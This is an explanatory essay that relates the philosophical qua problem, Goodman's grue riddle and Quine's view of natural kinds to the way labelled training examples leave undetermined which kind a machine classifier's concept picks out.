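# Why training examples do not fix which kind a learned concept picks out

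## Naming a kind from a sample and training on labelled examples

Reference is the relation between a word or concept and the thing or kind it is about. A kind is a class of things that share a property. A natural kind, such as gold, is one that supports many reliable generalisations, so a chemist who has found the melting point of one gold bar knows it for the rest. The extension of a word or concept is everything it correctly applies to, including cases nobody has met. Putnam (1975) points out in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that this notion of extension is an idealisation, since a word like "tree" has many borderline cases.

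A learner who picks up a concept from examples has seen only some of the things it applies to, and each of those things belongs to many kinds. The dog next door is also a mammal, a pet and a furry thing. Something has to make the learner's concept a concept of dogs, and the examples are unlikely to do so, because they are equally examples of the other kinds. Philosophers of language, who encountered this difficulty while trying to explain how words refer to things, call it the qua problem, from the Latin for "in the capacity of". It also arises in machine learning, when engineers train a system on labelled examples and more than one kind fits every label.

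### From descriptions to causal chains

Until the 1970s, most philosophers held some form of description theory. On this view, a speaker associates a name with a description, and the name refers to whatever fits that description. For example, "Gödel" refers to the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and "gold", on an old definition, refers to the yellow metal.

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), based on lectures he gave in 1970, contains the best-known attack on the theory. Kripke argues that people can use a name to refer to someone even when they know too little to identify that person or have false beliefs about them. A passer-by may know only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of people, yet still refer to Feynman by using his name. Many people know of Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, and Kripke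 had heard that Dedekind discovered them first. If the description determined whom they were talking about, those people would be talking about Dedekind, but they are talking about Peano. Kind words have the same problem. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and has the same concept of both, yet his word "elm" applies to elms and his word "beech" to beeches.

Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, considers this "ignorance and error" argument as close to a knock-down argument as philosophy has. He stresses that the cases are ordinary, so anyone who rejects them must hold that a great many names, as people ordinarily use them, do not refer to their supposed bearers. He grants that a description theory may well survive for "bachelor", and that Kripke's own case against description theories of "tiger" and "gold" relies more on another point, that a description can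 fit a kind without being a necessary truth about it. Defenders of description theories have responded with subtler descriptions, such as "whatever stands in the right causal relation to my use of this name". Devitt replies that few speakers know what the right relation is, and that if the relation holds, it explains the reference without the description. The dispute continues, but *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) reports that arguments of this family led many philosophers to give up description theories of natural kind terms.

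In the causal theory of reference, a term enters the language through contact with a sample, in what Kripke calls a baptism, and then applies to everything of the same kind as the sample. Kripke imagines people fixing the word "gold" as the substance that the items over there, or almost all of them, are made of. These people need not know what makes something the same kind. Chemists found out much later that gold is the element with atomic number 79, and on Kripke's account they were discovering the nature of something people had been naming for centuries. "Almost all" allows for a few pieces of fool's gold in the sample, which speakers throw out once they notice them. If the sample turns out to be a thorough mixture, speakers may say that there are two kinds of gold, or drop the word.

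After the baptism, the term passes from speaker to speaker. A person who learns it must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new use. The learner need not be able to describe the kind, recognise it, or remember who supplied the word. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, adds that communities divide the labour of identifying a kind. Many people buy and wear gold, a few can test for it, and the others rely on those few. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, warns that the label "causal" can mislead, because under the theory a word does not refer to whatever prompts someone to utter it. A friend's question prompts people to say "Aristotle" more often than Aristotle himself does.

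Putnam's best-known example is an imagined planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviates XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth and a double on Twin Earth might have had all the same beliefs about what each called "water". Putnam argues that their words still had different extensions, because each word applied to whatever was the same liquid as the local samples.

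### The qua problem

That argument, like the baptism of gold, depends on the phrase "the same liquid" or "the same kind", and any sample is the same as other things in many respects. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, imagines that the word "mammal" does not yet exist, and that she points at her cat and says "I dub this a 'mammal'". The cat is a mammal, but it is also feline, soft and orange, and she is in causal contact with all of these properties. What makes the new word apply to mammals and not to felines or orange things?

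Requiring the word to name a natural kind rules out softness and colour, but leaves open whether it names felines, mammals or vertebrates. These are nested natural kinds, and the cat has the underlying nature of each. The philosophers Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny pressed this point in the formulation that Reinikainen (2024) treats as classic in *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*. Philosophers still dispute whether the causal relation can itself single out one of the properties.

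As Reinikainen explains, Devitt and Sterelny raised the problem because people can name a species, a wider group or a single property, so there ought to be an explanation of why they name one of these rather than another on a given occasion. They did not doubt that "cat" means cat. We usually know what a human word names and lack only the explanation, but nobody starts out knowing what a newly trained machine's concept picks out.

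Asking what a concept is about raises two questions. The chain question is which link in the causal chain the concept is about. A dog causes a state in a viewer's brain by way of reflected light and a pattern on the retina, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists as a standard difficulty for causal theories why such a state should mean "dog" and not "retinal projection of a dog". For a program that sorts photographs, the links include the animal, its image and the pixel values. The breadth question is how wide a class the concept covers: dogs alone, the whole dog family, or perhaps dogs and any fox that looks like a dog in poor light.

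Even a good answer to the chain question can leave the breadth question open. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, discusses cells in a toad's midbrain that fire when a worm goes by. Philosophers who agree that the firing is about the worm, and not about a worm-shaped patch on the retina, still disagree over whether it means "worm", "edible snack" or "small elongated object moving along its longest axis". A strip of card pulled lengthwise past the toad would fit only the last of these. Garson favours Fred Dretske's answer to the chain question: if the sight of a rattlesnake and its sound both produce the same inner state in an animal, the only non-arbitrary choice is that the state is about the snake, since there is no more reason to pick the image than the sound. If that is right, the state might still cover rattlesnakes, snakes in general, or anything dangerous of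 about that shape.

What follows is about the breadth question, which also arises in research on neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the question of what makes a representation one of cats rather than of dogs or cat-shaped things.

### How engineers train a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. Suppose engineers want one that picks out photographs of dogs. They collect photographs, and people label each one "dog" or "not dog". The program receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values, in effect a long list of numbers. The program is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them, and it calculates the probability that a photograph's label is "dog".

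Training adjusts the program's parameters. A loss function turns the mismatch between output and label into a single number. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. The training software averages the loss over a batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower that average, and moves each parameter a small step that way. If θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the average loss and η for the size of the step, each update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). After many thousands of updates, the outputs match the labels on most or all of the training examples. Nobody writes in by hand what the program should look for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe how early layers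 in a network that learns from raw pixels may come to detect edges, while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects and larger structures.

A program could reach a low loss by memorising its examples. To check for this, engineers set some labelled photographs aside before training and measure how well the trained program does on them. These held-out photographs normally come from the same source as the others. The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which a learner's examples come. A high score on held-out data is good evidence of how well the program will do on further photographs from that distribution, but much weaker evidence of how well it will do on photographs from anywhere else.

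In this procedure, the word "dog" only marks which examples go together. Suppose the collection contains dogs, cats, birds and furniture, but no wolves, foxes or jackals. The cats, labelled "not dog", rule out "mammal" and "pet" as what the label marks, but they don't rule out "canid", the family that includes dogs, wolves and foxes. Dog and canid are therefore coextensive on the training data, meaning that they apply to the same examples. A labeller with canids in mind would have produced the same labels as one with dogs in mind, and given the same starting parameters, every loss and update would also have been the same. Held-out photographs would not reveal the difference either, as long as their source contains no wild canids.

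Like Kripke's baptism, training starts from a sample and is meant to reach beyond it. Training can succeed despite a few wrong labels, just as a baptism of gold can succeed when the sample includes some fool's gold. But the person at the baptism can think "that substance" or "that species" while pointing, and nothing in the update rule corresponds to this thought. The rule works from the inputs, the labels, and whatever biases come from the formula and the size and order of the steps.

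### Prediction and reference

Suppose the finished classifier is shown a photograph of a wolf and outputs "dog" with a probability of 0.97. The question of prediction is what the system will do with a new case like this, which can be answered by running the program. The question of reference is what the system's concept is about, which determines which of its answers are mistakes. If the concept is of dogs, the system has misclassified the wolf. If it is of canids, the system has classified the wolf correctly, and the people who read its output as "dog" are mistaken.

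The output does not help us choose between these descriptions. Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor. Suppose a fox in bad light triggers the same state in a viewer that dogs usually trigger. If a concept covers whatever triggers it, this one covers both dogs and foxes, and the viewer made no mistake. A purely causal account therefore needs a principled reason to say that the viewer mistook a fox for a dog, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no commonly accepted one. Landau and Keren apply the point to neural networks, where an internal state may correlate with many things at once and the correlations do not determine which of them it represents.

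Engineers can get round this in practice by measuring mistakes against what they intended, and by that standard labelling the wolf "dog" is plainly an error. But the standard comes from the engineers rather than the network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes derived meaning, which a mark such as "%" has because people have agreed on it, from the underived meaning that thoughts seem to have without any such agreement. The tag "dog" on the program's output has derived meaning, but agreeing on the tag doesn't settle whether the state inside the network also has a content of its own, or how broad that content is.

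What a classifier will output and which kind its concept picks out are separate questions. A complete table of its outputs would not show which were correct and which were mistakes. Knowing that its concept is of dogs would not be enough to predict every output, because a system with that concept can still misclassify a fox at dusk. A farmer who uses the classifier to open a gate for sheepdogs needs to predict its outputs, since a wolf that gets through is just as dangerous to the sheep whether the system made a mistake or its concept included wolves from the start. An engineer who has to repair the classifier needs to know which of the two happened.

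## How different kinds come to share every training example

The dog classifier's answer on the wolf could be interpreted in two ways because the kinds dog and canid both fitted every label in its training data. Any kind that fits every label is a candidate kind. Candidates can fit the same examples for different reasons, and an engineer who wants to distinguish them needs to know the reason, because a photograph that distinguishes one pair may not distinguish another.

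### Four ways to coincide on a sample

Suppose people label photographs of elephants "yes" and photographs of birds, fish and furniture "no". Every elephant is a mammal, so the kinds elephant and mammal both fit the labels. These kinds are nested, meaning that one contains the other, so only mammals other than elephants, such as zebras, can distinguish them. More photographs of elephants would fit both kinds, but a single photograph of a zebra labeled "no" would rule out mammal.

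Cows and grassy backgrounds can share every training example because they are correlated. Farmers keep cows in fields, so every cow in a collection of photographs may be standing on grass. If the other photographs show streets and living rooms, grass predicts the label "cow" as well as a cow does. Each is a cue, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the label, whether or not it is the intended one. Neither kind contains the other, so a photograph can fit either one alone, as with a cow on a beach or a meadow with no cow in it.

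Nelson Goodman found a similar difficulty in a method that Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1928 for recovering properties from similarities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates the difficulty with six bars coloured in black, green and red. The method records only which pairs of bars have a colour in common. If a group of bars are all similar to one another and no other bar can be added, the method treats them as the bars that share one colour. In a favourable case it recovers all three colours. But if every bar with green also has black, the green bars are part of the larger black group and do not form a separate one, so the method misses green. Goodman called this the constant companionship difficulty.

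Other candidates are gerrymandered, meaning that someone has drawn their boundaries to make them fit the examples. Goodman's example is grue. Roughly, a grue thing is green if someone examines it before a certain future date and blue otherwise, so every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Anyone can construct such a kind by taking one that fits a sample and changing its boundary somewhere outside the sample. More data will eliminate a particular gerrymandered kind, but as long as some cases remain unexamined, another one will fit the larger sample.

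Two kinds can share every training example because nobody has yet told them apart. Mineralogists took jade for a single mineral until 1863, when the French mineralogist Alexis Damour published chemical analyses distinguishing nephrite, which contains calcium and magnesium, from jadeite, which contains sodium and aluminium. A collector in 1850 might have taught an assistant the word "jade" from a tray of carvings that all happened to be nephrite. Every carving would have belonged both to nephrite and to the wider kind that includes both minerals. These kinds are nested, like elephant and mammal, but someone teaching the word "elephant" can think of adding a zebra, whereas the collector had no reason to think of adding a piece of jadeite.

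### The version space

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" in the 1970s for the set of hypotheses that fit all the labels. Let H be the set of hypotheses that a learner can consider, where each hypothesis h gives a label h(u) to every possible input u. Let the training examples be the pairs (u₁, ℓ₁), …, (uₙ, ℓₙ) of inputs and labels. The version space is then

V = {h ∈ H : h(uᵢ) = ℓᵢ for every i}.

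The data settle the label of a new input only if every hypothesis in V gives it the same label. Suppose V contains only "elephant" and "mammal". Both label a trout "no", so its label is settled. The zebra's label is not settled, because "mammal" gives "yes" and "elephant" gives "no".

Let x be 1 if a photograph contains a cow and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if the background is grass and 0 if it isn't. There are four possible inputs, and a Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Suppose some training photographs have both a cow and grass and are labeled 1, and the rest have neither and are labeled 0. These labels fix two of a function's four values and leave the other two free, so 2² = 4 functions fit every training example.

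| Photograph | x | y | x AND y | x OR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No cow, no grass (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grass without a cow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four remaining functions are "cow", "grass", "cow on grass" and "cow or grass". They agree on both kinds of photograph in the training data but disagree on the two mixed cases, the cow on the beach and the empty meadow. A majority vote would not settle the label for the cow on the beach, since two functions give it a 1 and two give it a 0. A million more photographs of cows on grass would not rule out any of the four, but one labeled photograph of each mixed case would rule out all but one. If the cow on the beach is labeled 1, only "cow" and "cow or grass" remain, and if the empty meadow is then labeled 0, only "cow" remains.

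Ten binary features give 1,024 possible inputs. If people label 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ functions, or nearly 17 million, still fit those labels. On each of the 24 unlabeled inputs, exactly half of these functions output 1 and the other half output 0.

Restricting H makes learning easier. If H contains only functions of a single feature, "cow" and "grass" are the only hypotheses that fit the training examples, and one mixed photograph is enough to rule one of them out. But the learner's designer chose this restriction, and the photographs give no reason to think it is correct. Restricting H can also hide a relevant difference. Suppose the collector's assistant describes stones only by colour, polish and toughness. Every hypothesis in the version space V may then agree that a new piece of jadeite is jade, because none of them can express the difference in chemistry. Agreement within V settles a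 label only if H contained the right hypothesis to begin with.

In science, infinitely many hypotheses fit the data. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that this is a practical matter as well as a logical one, since a scientist can always ask whether the apparatus was malfunctioning on a particular day. Each such supposition can reconcile a theory with a reading that otherwise contradicts it, and scientists can test only a small fraction of them.

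### No free lunch

A classifier has to output something for the cow on the beach, even though the training data don't determine the answer. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that no learning method is better than any other at such guesses when we average over every possible way the labels could have gone. This result is known as a no-free-lunch theorem.

When labels are yes or no, each function that fits the training data can be paired with one that differs from it only on a given unseen input. The second function also fits the data, because that input isn't in it. Whatever the learner answers for that input is right for one function in each pair and wrong for the other, so it is right for exactly half of the functions that fit. This is true of every unseen input, so every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over these functions, is 50 per cent.

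The cow example illustrates this. A learner that settles on "cow" gets both mixed photographs right if the true rule is "cow", neither if it is "grass", and one if it is "cow on grass" or "cow or grass", so on average it gets one of the two right. A learner that settles on any of the other three functions has the same average. Wolpert's result also applies to methods of choosing between learners. Averaged over the possible true rules, an engineer who kept whichever program did worst on held-out examples would do as well as one who kept the best.

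This conclusion depends on several assumptions. Wolpert counts errors only on inputs that did not appear in training, and he treats all mistakes of the same kind as equally bad. The choice of training inputs must not depend on the labels of the unseen inputs, as it can when a helpful teacher picks the examples. Most importantly, the average gives every labelling equal weight. In the ten-feature case, nearly all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible labellings are as patternless as a record of coin tosses, and no learner could work out the rest of such a labelling from a part of it.

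The labellings that people care about are rarely like that, so Wolpert's theorem is consistent with learning succeeding, and with some learners doing better than others in practice. But a learner that does better than chance on unseen inputs does so because its inductive bias fits the world. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one candidate to another when both fit the data equally well. The theorem doesn't specify which bias to have. Most people would start with a bias towards green and against grue, but Goodman showed that this is surprisingly hard to justify.

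### Goodman's riddle

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nothing guarantees that past regularities will continue. Goodman accepted this and asked instead which regularities we expect to continue and what distinguishes them. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that every man in the room is. The two inferences have the same logical form, so the difference must lie in the predicates, the words for the properties. Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones.

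The problem is especially serious with the concept grue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a thing as grue if it is green and examined before a time t, or blue and not examined before t. No stone has to change colour at t, because a green emerald examined before t is still grue afterwards.

Suppose that t is still in the future and that a gemologist has a notebook full of entries such as "this emerald is green". Each entry is dated before t, so by the definition it is equivalent to "this emerald is grue". The notebook therefore contains as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green", and no counterexample to either. Yet the two generalisations conflict about the first emerald dug up after t, which will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue. In version-space terms, whether an emerald was first examined before t is a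 feature that has had the same value in every example so far, so no label in the notebook can fix what happens when that value changes.

Carnap proposed in 1947 that projectible predicates are purely qualitative, meaning that their definitions do not refer to particular times or places. This would rule out "grue", whose definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that whether a predicate's definition mentions a date depends on which predicates are taken as basic. He used a companion predicate, "bleen", which applies to a thing if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to learn ours by definition. For them, a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody examines it before t and it is bleen, and their definition of "blue" mentions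 t as well.

The definitions are symmetrical, so whether a predicate mentions a date depends on which language one starts from. It may well be right to object that people can see that a thing is green without looking at a calendar, but that is a claim about eyes and instruments. Neither the logical form of the hypotheses nor the definitions of the words could establish it.

### Goodman's answer and its critics

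Goodman's own solution, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), relies on how words have been used in the past. People have used "green", and other words that apply to the same things, in many past predictions, and have hardly ever used "grue", so he calls "green" the better entrenched predicate. When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some positive instances, no negative ones and some cases left to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. If neither of two conflicting hypotheses has the better entrenched predicate, Goodman counts both as nonprojectible. A new predicate can inherit entrenchment from an older one to which it is suitably related.

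Goodman's rule gives the right answer about emeralds, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, notes that for all we know our entrenched words reflect an accident of history. A community that had always made its predictions with "grue" would be following the rule as faithfully as we are. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, sees two relativist consequences: the reliability of inductive knowledge comes to depend on the language one speaks, and, more radically, the kinds of things there are may depend on it too.

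Goodman would have been less troubled by this than his critics are. He thought it was a mistake to demand a guarantee, and he compared induction with deduction. We accept rules of logic because they agree with the inferences we find valid, and we give up particular inferences when they break rules we are unwilling to change. He thought this mutual adjustment, later called reflective equilibrium, is the only justification either kind of inference can have. Hatef also points out that Goodman did not separate language from the world, since languages develop through dealings with it.

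Even if we accept Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, it does little to resolve the other kinds of coincidence. "Elephant" and "mammal" both have long histories, as do "cow" and "grass", so his rule either leaves the choice within each pair open or makes it depend on a count of past uses that seems irrelevant. With jade, the rule may even favour the wrong word. A chemist needs the two new words, but the rule favours the old one unless the new ones can inherit enough entrenchment from it. A network that learns from pixels has never made a prediction in words, so it has no entrenched predicates of its own.

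### Quine on similarity and natural kinds

In 1969 the American philosopher W. V. Quine looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in the minds of the people making the predictions. For Quine, a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of some kind, and things of a kind are similar to one another. We expect the next emerald to be green because green emeralds strike us as alike, whereas a grue emerald from before t and one from after t would not strike us that way.

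In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes the sense of similarity as an animal endowment and presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it leads to reasonably successful predictions. Ancestors who grouped things in ways that led to bad predictions about food and predators would have left fewer descendants. In Quine's view, this inborn sense changes as a person grows up, and science eventually replaces it with standards of similarity that come from theories. Biologists, for example, group whales with cows even though whales look like fish.

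Quine's account explains why "green" comes naturally to us and "grue" does not, but it is less clear how it could justify the preference. All of our ancestors lived before t, and up to t a creature that grouped things by greenness would have made predictions as successful as those of one that grouped them by grueness. Natural selection has therefore also worked only on cases in which the two kinds coincide. A defender of Quine can answer that an animal that detected grue would need some way to track when each thing was first seen, and that evolving this ability would take a lot of resources for no benefit. This is a good reason to expect animals to track green, but it does not yet show that emeralds are likely to stay green.

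Hatef states the worry that any attempt to let science pick out the projectible predicates is circular. Science relies on induction, so if induction needs projectible predicates, science must have had them already. Quine was content with this. He denied that philosophers must solve the problem of induction before relying on scientific results, including those of evolutionary biology.

Other philosophers are realists about the difference. They hold that some predicates correspond to real divisions in nature and others do not, and David Lewis expected physics to discover which do. Hatef discusses Hilary Kornblith's argument that a tiny sample can be enough if the population is uniform in the relevant respect. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron from a fairly small number of oil drops, and Erwin Chargaff based his rules about the composition of DNA on nine types of organism.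 They were right to generalise because all electrons have the same charge and DNA has a common structure.

But Kornblith's proposal assumes the relevant kind is already known. A piece of copper that melts at 1,085 °C is also a piece of metal. Copper has a uniform melting point, while melting points vary among metals; tin, for example, melts at 232 °C. Someone with only the one piece cannot tell which of the two kinds the measurement generalizes to. Hatef concedes that the appeal to natural kinds is still circular, and suggests relying on general philosophical arguments that scientific kinds are real. Hatef acknowledges that this works only if those arguments do not themselves depend on induction.

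### Features that people cannot see

Even if Quine is right that our sense of similarity is a fairly good guide to the world, it may not be the only good one. Buckner argues this point using adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network misclassify them. In the best-known case, a change too slight for people to notice led a network to label a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. An image that fooled one network often fooled others too, and into giving the same wrong label. That would be odd if such errors came from overfitting, as researchers first thought, with each network learning accidental quirks of its own training set.

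In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images imperceptibly so that a network would assign them to a different class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on these images alone. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet the new network did well on ordinary photographs, so it must have learned from patterns that people cannot see and that also occur in real pictures of cats. When the researchers removed such patterns from a training set, networks trained on it were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. The patterns therefore help networks classify images, including images they were not trained on.

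This case has the same structure as the cow on the beach. In ordinary photographs, a panda's visible shape occurs together with an invisible pattern, and the altered photograph is a mixed case that has the shape without the pattern. It also resembles the jade case, because before anyone discovered adversarial examples, there was no word for the invisible pattern, and nobody would have thought to collect photographs that had the shape but lacked the pattern.

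Buckner thinks the finding reopens a question that Quine seemed to have settled. Quine's argument gives us a practical reason to trust the similarities we notice, but no reason to think the properties we miss are unprojectible. If a network predicts better with properties that no human can perceive, a pragmatist like Quine should be willing to use them.

Buckner's answer is more cautious, because a feature can be useful for prediction and still be an artifact, a by-product of the way an instrument processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph carries information about where the light was coming from, but there was no flare in the scene. Buckner once lived near a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees set off a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura perfectly predicted being in that forest on a sunny day, but nobody would call it a property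 of the forest. On the other hand, some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and may see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. We would be wrong to dismiss those colours as artifacts just because we cannot see them.

To tell real patterns from artifacts, Buckner suggests tracing how different design choices give rise to different features, and checking whether the same feature appears when very different learning methods are applied to the same data. Agreement between similar networks would be weak evidence, since they might share an artifact, as two cameras with the same lens share a flare. Buckner also recommends intervening on features. If chemists could manipulate a feature of a protein to make it fold differently, that feature would have a strong claim to be real. What counts as an artifact still depends partly on purpose, since a film director may want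 lens flares. These tests can show that a pattern is real, but not that it is the one the people who wrote the labels had in mind.

### Measurement as a way to break the symmetry

Scorzato tries to build an argument from the earlier idea that people can see green without a calendar. Many scientists have said that good theories explain the most facts with the fewest assumptions. But anyone can define a new symbol Ξ so that a whole theory becomes the single assumption Ξ = 0, just as anyone can define "grue" so that a strange hypothesis becomes a short one. Scorzato proposes that although we can define whatever words we like, we have much less choice about what we can measure directly.

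He starts by requiring that a single direct measurement give a central value and a convex region of error around it. A region is convex if it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. A thermometer reading may be 20 ± 1 °C, but no single direct reading can be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 °C".

Suppose that t is midnight, and that someone finds an emerald at about that time and measures its colour as green, with a clock that may be a minute out. In terms of colour and time, the result is a single block of possibilities, in which the stone is some shade of green at some moment between 23:59 and 00:01. In terms of grue and bleen, the same result splits into two separate blocks, because the stone is grue if the time was before midnight and bleen if it was after. Someone who uses grue and bleen could fill the gap between the blocks, but this would admit possibilities that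 the measurement excluded, such as a blue stone just after midnight. Keeping only one of the blocks would assume more precision than the clock provides.

Scorzato argues that a device that detected grue directly, with competitive precision, would need new physical laws and a new measurable quantity. That quantity could not replace colour, because even if all emeralds are grue, plenty of other things stay green after midnight and the theory has to describe them too. The grue theory would therefore need more assumptions than the green one. To make such comparisons exact, Scorzato defines a theory's complexity as the length of its assumptions in their shortest equivalent formulation. Equivalent formulations must agree on the logic, on what is measurable, and on how precisely it can be measured. The formulation Ξ = 0 does not normally qualify, because nobody can measure Ξ directly with a convex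 error.

Scorzato provides an asymmetry between green and grue that does not depend on which words a community uses, and Goodman's argument from definitions does not remove it. He does not offer convexity as a solution by itself, because science uses quantities that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and a theory made of perfectly measurable quantities can still be a simple rule with an absurd list of exceptions. He also does not argue that the less complex theory is more likely to be true, which he regards as Hume's problem again.

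The asymmetry does little to help choose between cows and grass, because both are ordinary kinds whose definitions don't refer to a time or require a new law of physics. A test that preferred the shorter description might even favor grass, since a patch of green texture can probably be specified more briefly in pixel values than the shape of a cow from every angle.

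## Why the causal link to the examples does not select one kind

Goodman's emeralds and the photographs of cows each fit more than one kind, so a list of examples doesn't settle which kind a concept picks out. A causal theory of reference can also appeal to how the examples affected the person who learned from them. Light from an emerald reached the gemologist's eye and led to an entry in the notebook. If the emerald had this effect because it was green, and not because it was grue, the causal link might settle which kind the concept picks out.

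### The elephant in the forest

Papic discusses the case of Adam, who is walking through a forest when he meets a strange large creature and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". The creature is an elephant, but it is also a mammal, and it is grey and loud. The argument against a purely causal theory has four premises:

1. If causal contact alone fixes what a new word names, the word names whatever kind the namer was in contact with.
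2. Adam was in contact with an elephant, a mammal, a grey thing and a loud thing, all through the same animal.
3. These kinds have different extensions. A mouse is a mammal but not an elephant, and a rain cloud is grey but not a mammal.
4. "Elephant" names exactly one of these kinds.

It follows that contact alone did not fix what "elephant" names.

The worry predates the term "qua problem", which Kim Sterelny introduced in 1983. Papic's doctoral thesis, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, mentions Peter Geach, who held that pointing at Nixon is not enough to name him, because the gesture could equally pick out his nose. On Geach's view, the namer also has to think of what he is naming as a man. Sterelny found that Adam's contact with an animal leaves three things undetermined: whether he named that animal or a kind; if the animal, whether he named all of it or only the part he could see;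 and if a kind, which kind.

Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, describes Sterelny's own answer from 1983, which set two requirements for the namer. The namer must have in mind some causal powers of the sample, as someone naming cats might think of them as mouse-catchers, and must be able to tell members of the kind from other things fairly reliably. Richard Miller objected in 1992 that someone who can pick out kangaroos can also pick out hopping marsupials, tourist attractions and sources of food, so the ability does not single out one of these classes. Jutronić adds that a cat has some of its powers because it is a cat and others because it is an animal. A namer who has to decide which powers count faces the original problem again.

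### Adding a thought to the contact

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny concluded in their textbook *Language and Reality* (1987) that causal contact with a sample is not enough to determine which kind is being named. On their hybrid theory, the namer must also think of the sample under some general heading, such as "animal" or "material object". The heading does not have to identify the kind by itself, because contact with the sample also helps determine it. A namer who thinks "that species of animal" cannot be naming greyness or loudness, which are not species, or mammals, which are a much wider group.

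The heading matters only when someone introduces the word. People who learn the word later can be badly wrong about the kind and still refer to it, as speakers who believed whales were fish still referred to whales. The hybrid theory therefore keeps most of the causal theory's appeal, but it has drawbacks.

One problem with the hybrid theory is that the person who introduces a word can also be wrong about what it names. Suppose kangaroos turned out to be angels. Many people would say that we had been talking about kangaroos all along and had been wrong about what they were. But if the person who introduced the word was thinking "that species of animal", the hybrid theory implies that the word never named anything. Philosophers disagree about such far-fetched cases, but some real cases look similar. Whoever first used a word for light probably had ideas about it that nothing in the world fits,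 yet we take that person to have been talking about light.

A second problem is a regress. Something has to make the concept of a species in Adam's thought pick out species and not some other grouping. If another thought does this, the same question arises about that thought. If contact alone does it, we need to know why contact works for "species" when it failed for "elephant". Papic describes this as passing the referential buck. Devitt and Sterelny saw the difficulty and supposed that some basic terms must get their reference without descriptions, but they did not specify how those terms avoid the qua problem.

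*The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* (Douglas 2018) discusses an example, much like grue, that Martin Kusch uses to argue for the regress. "Kripnam" stands for something that is Saul Kripke before 2006 and Hilary Putnam afterwards. Someone names a baby "Kripke" while thinking "I am naming this individual". A sceptic can ask why "individual" applies only to ordinary people and not to things like Kripnam. The sceptic can ask the same question about any further words the namer offers in explanation.

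Douglas replies that other speakers would not accept such a use of "individual", and that what they accept depends on the word's causal history. Jutronić objects that this explains how a community keeps using a word it already has, but not the first naming. Her objection seems right about Adam, who has no earlier speakers of "elephant" to correct him, though he has a community that taught him "animal".

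The last drawback matters mainly to philosophers who hoped to explain reference in physical terms. Causal contact is a physical relation, so a purely causal theory would explain how words refer to things without assuming that anything already refers to something. The hybrid theory does assume this, because it relies on a thought that is already about species or animals.

### The hot acid and the beaker

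Max Deutsch (2021), in *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference*, defends the purely causal theory by arguing that the qua problem is an illusion. He builds his defence on an example from Miller, in which someone pours hot acid into a cold glass beaker and it breaks. The liquid was both hot and acidic, but it clearly broke the glass because it was hot. Deutsch argues that causes in general produce their effects because of some of their properties and not others. On his view, the animal in the forest caused Adam to speak because it was an elephant, not because it was loud, so "elephant" names elephants.

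This is a serious reply. Adam met something that was grey, loud and a mammal, but Deutsch can deny that its greyness or loudness was involved in the right way. Adam also need not know anything about elephants, so the theory can accommodate the cases of ignorance and error that led people to abandon description theories. Deutsch accepts that Adam must want to name something, but denies that the content of any particular thought helps determine what the word names.

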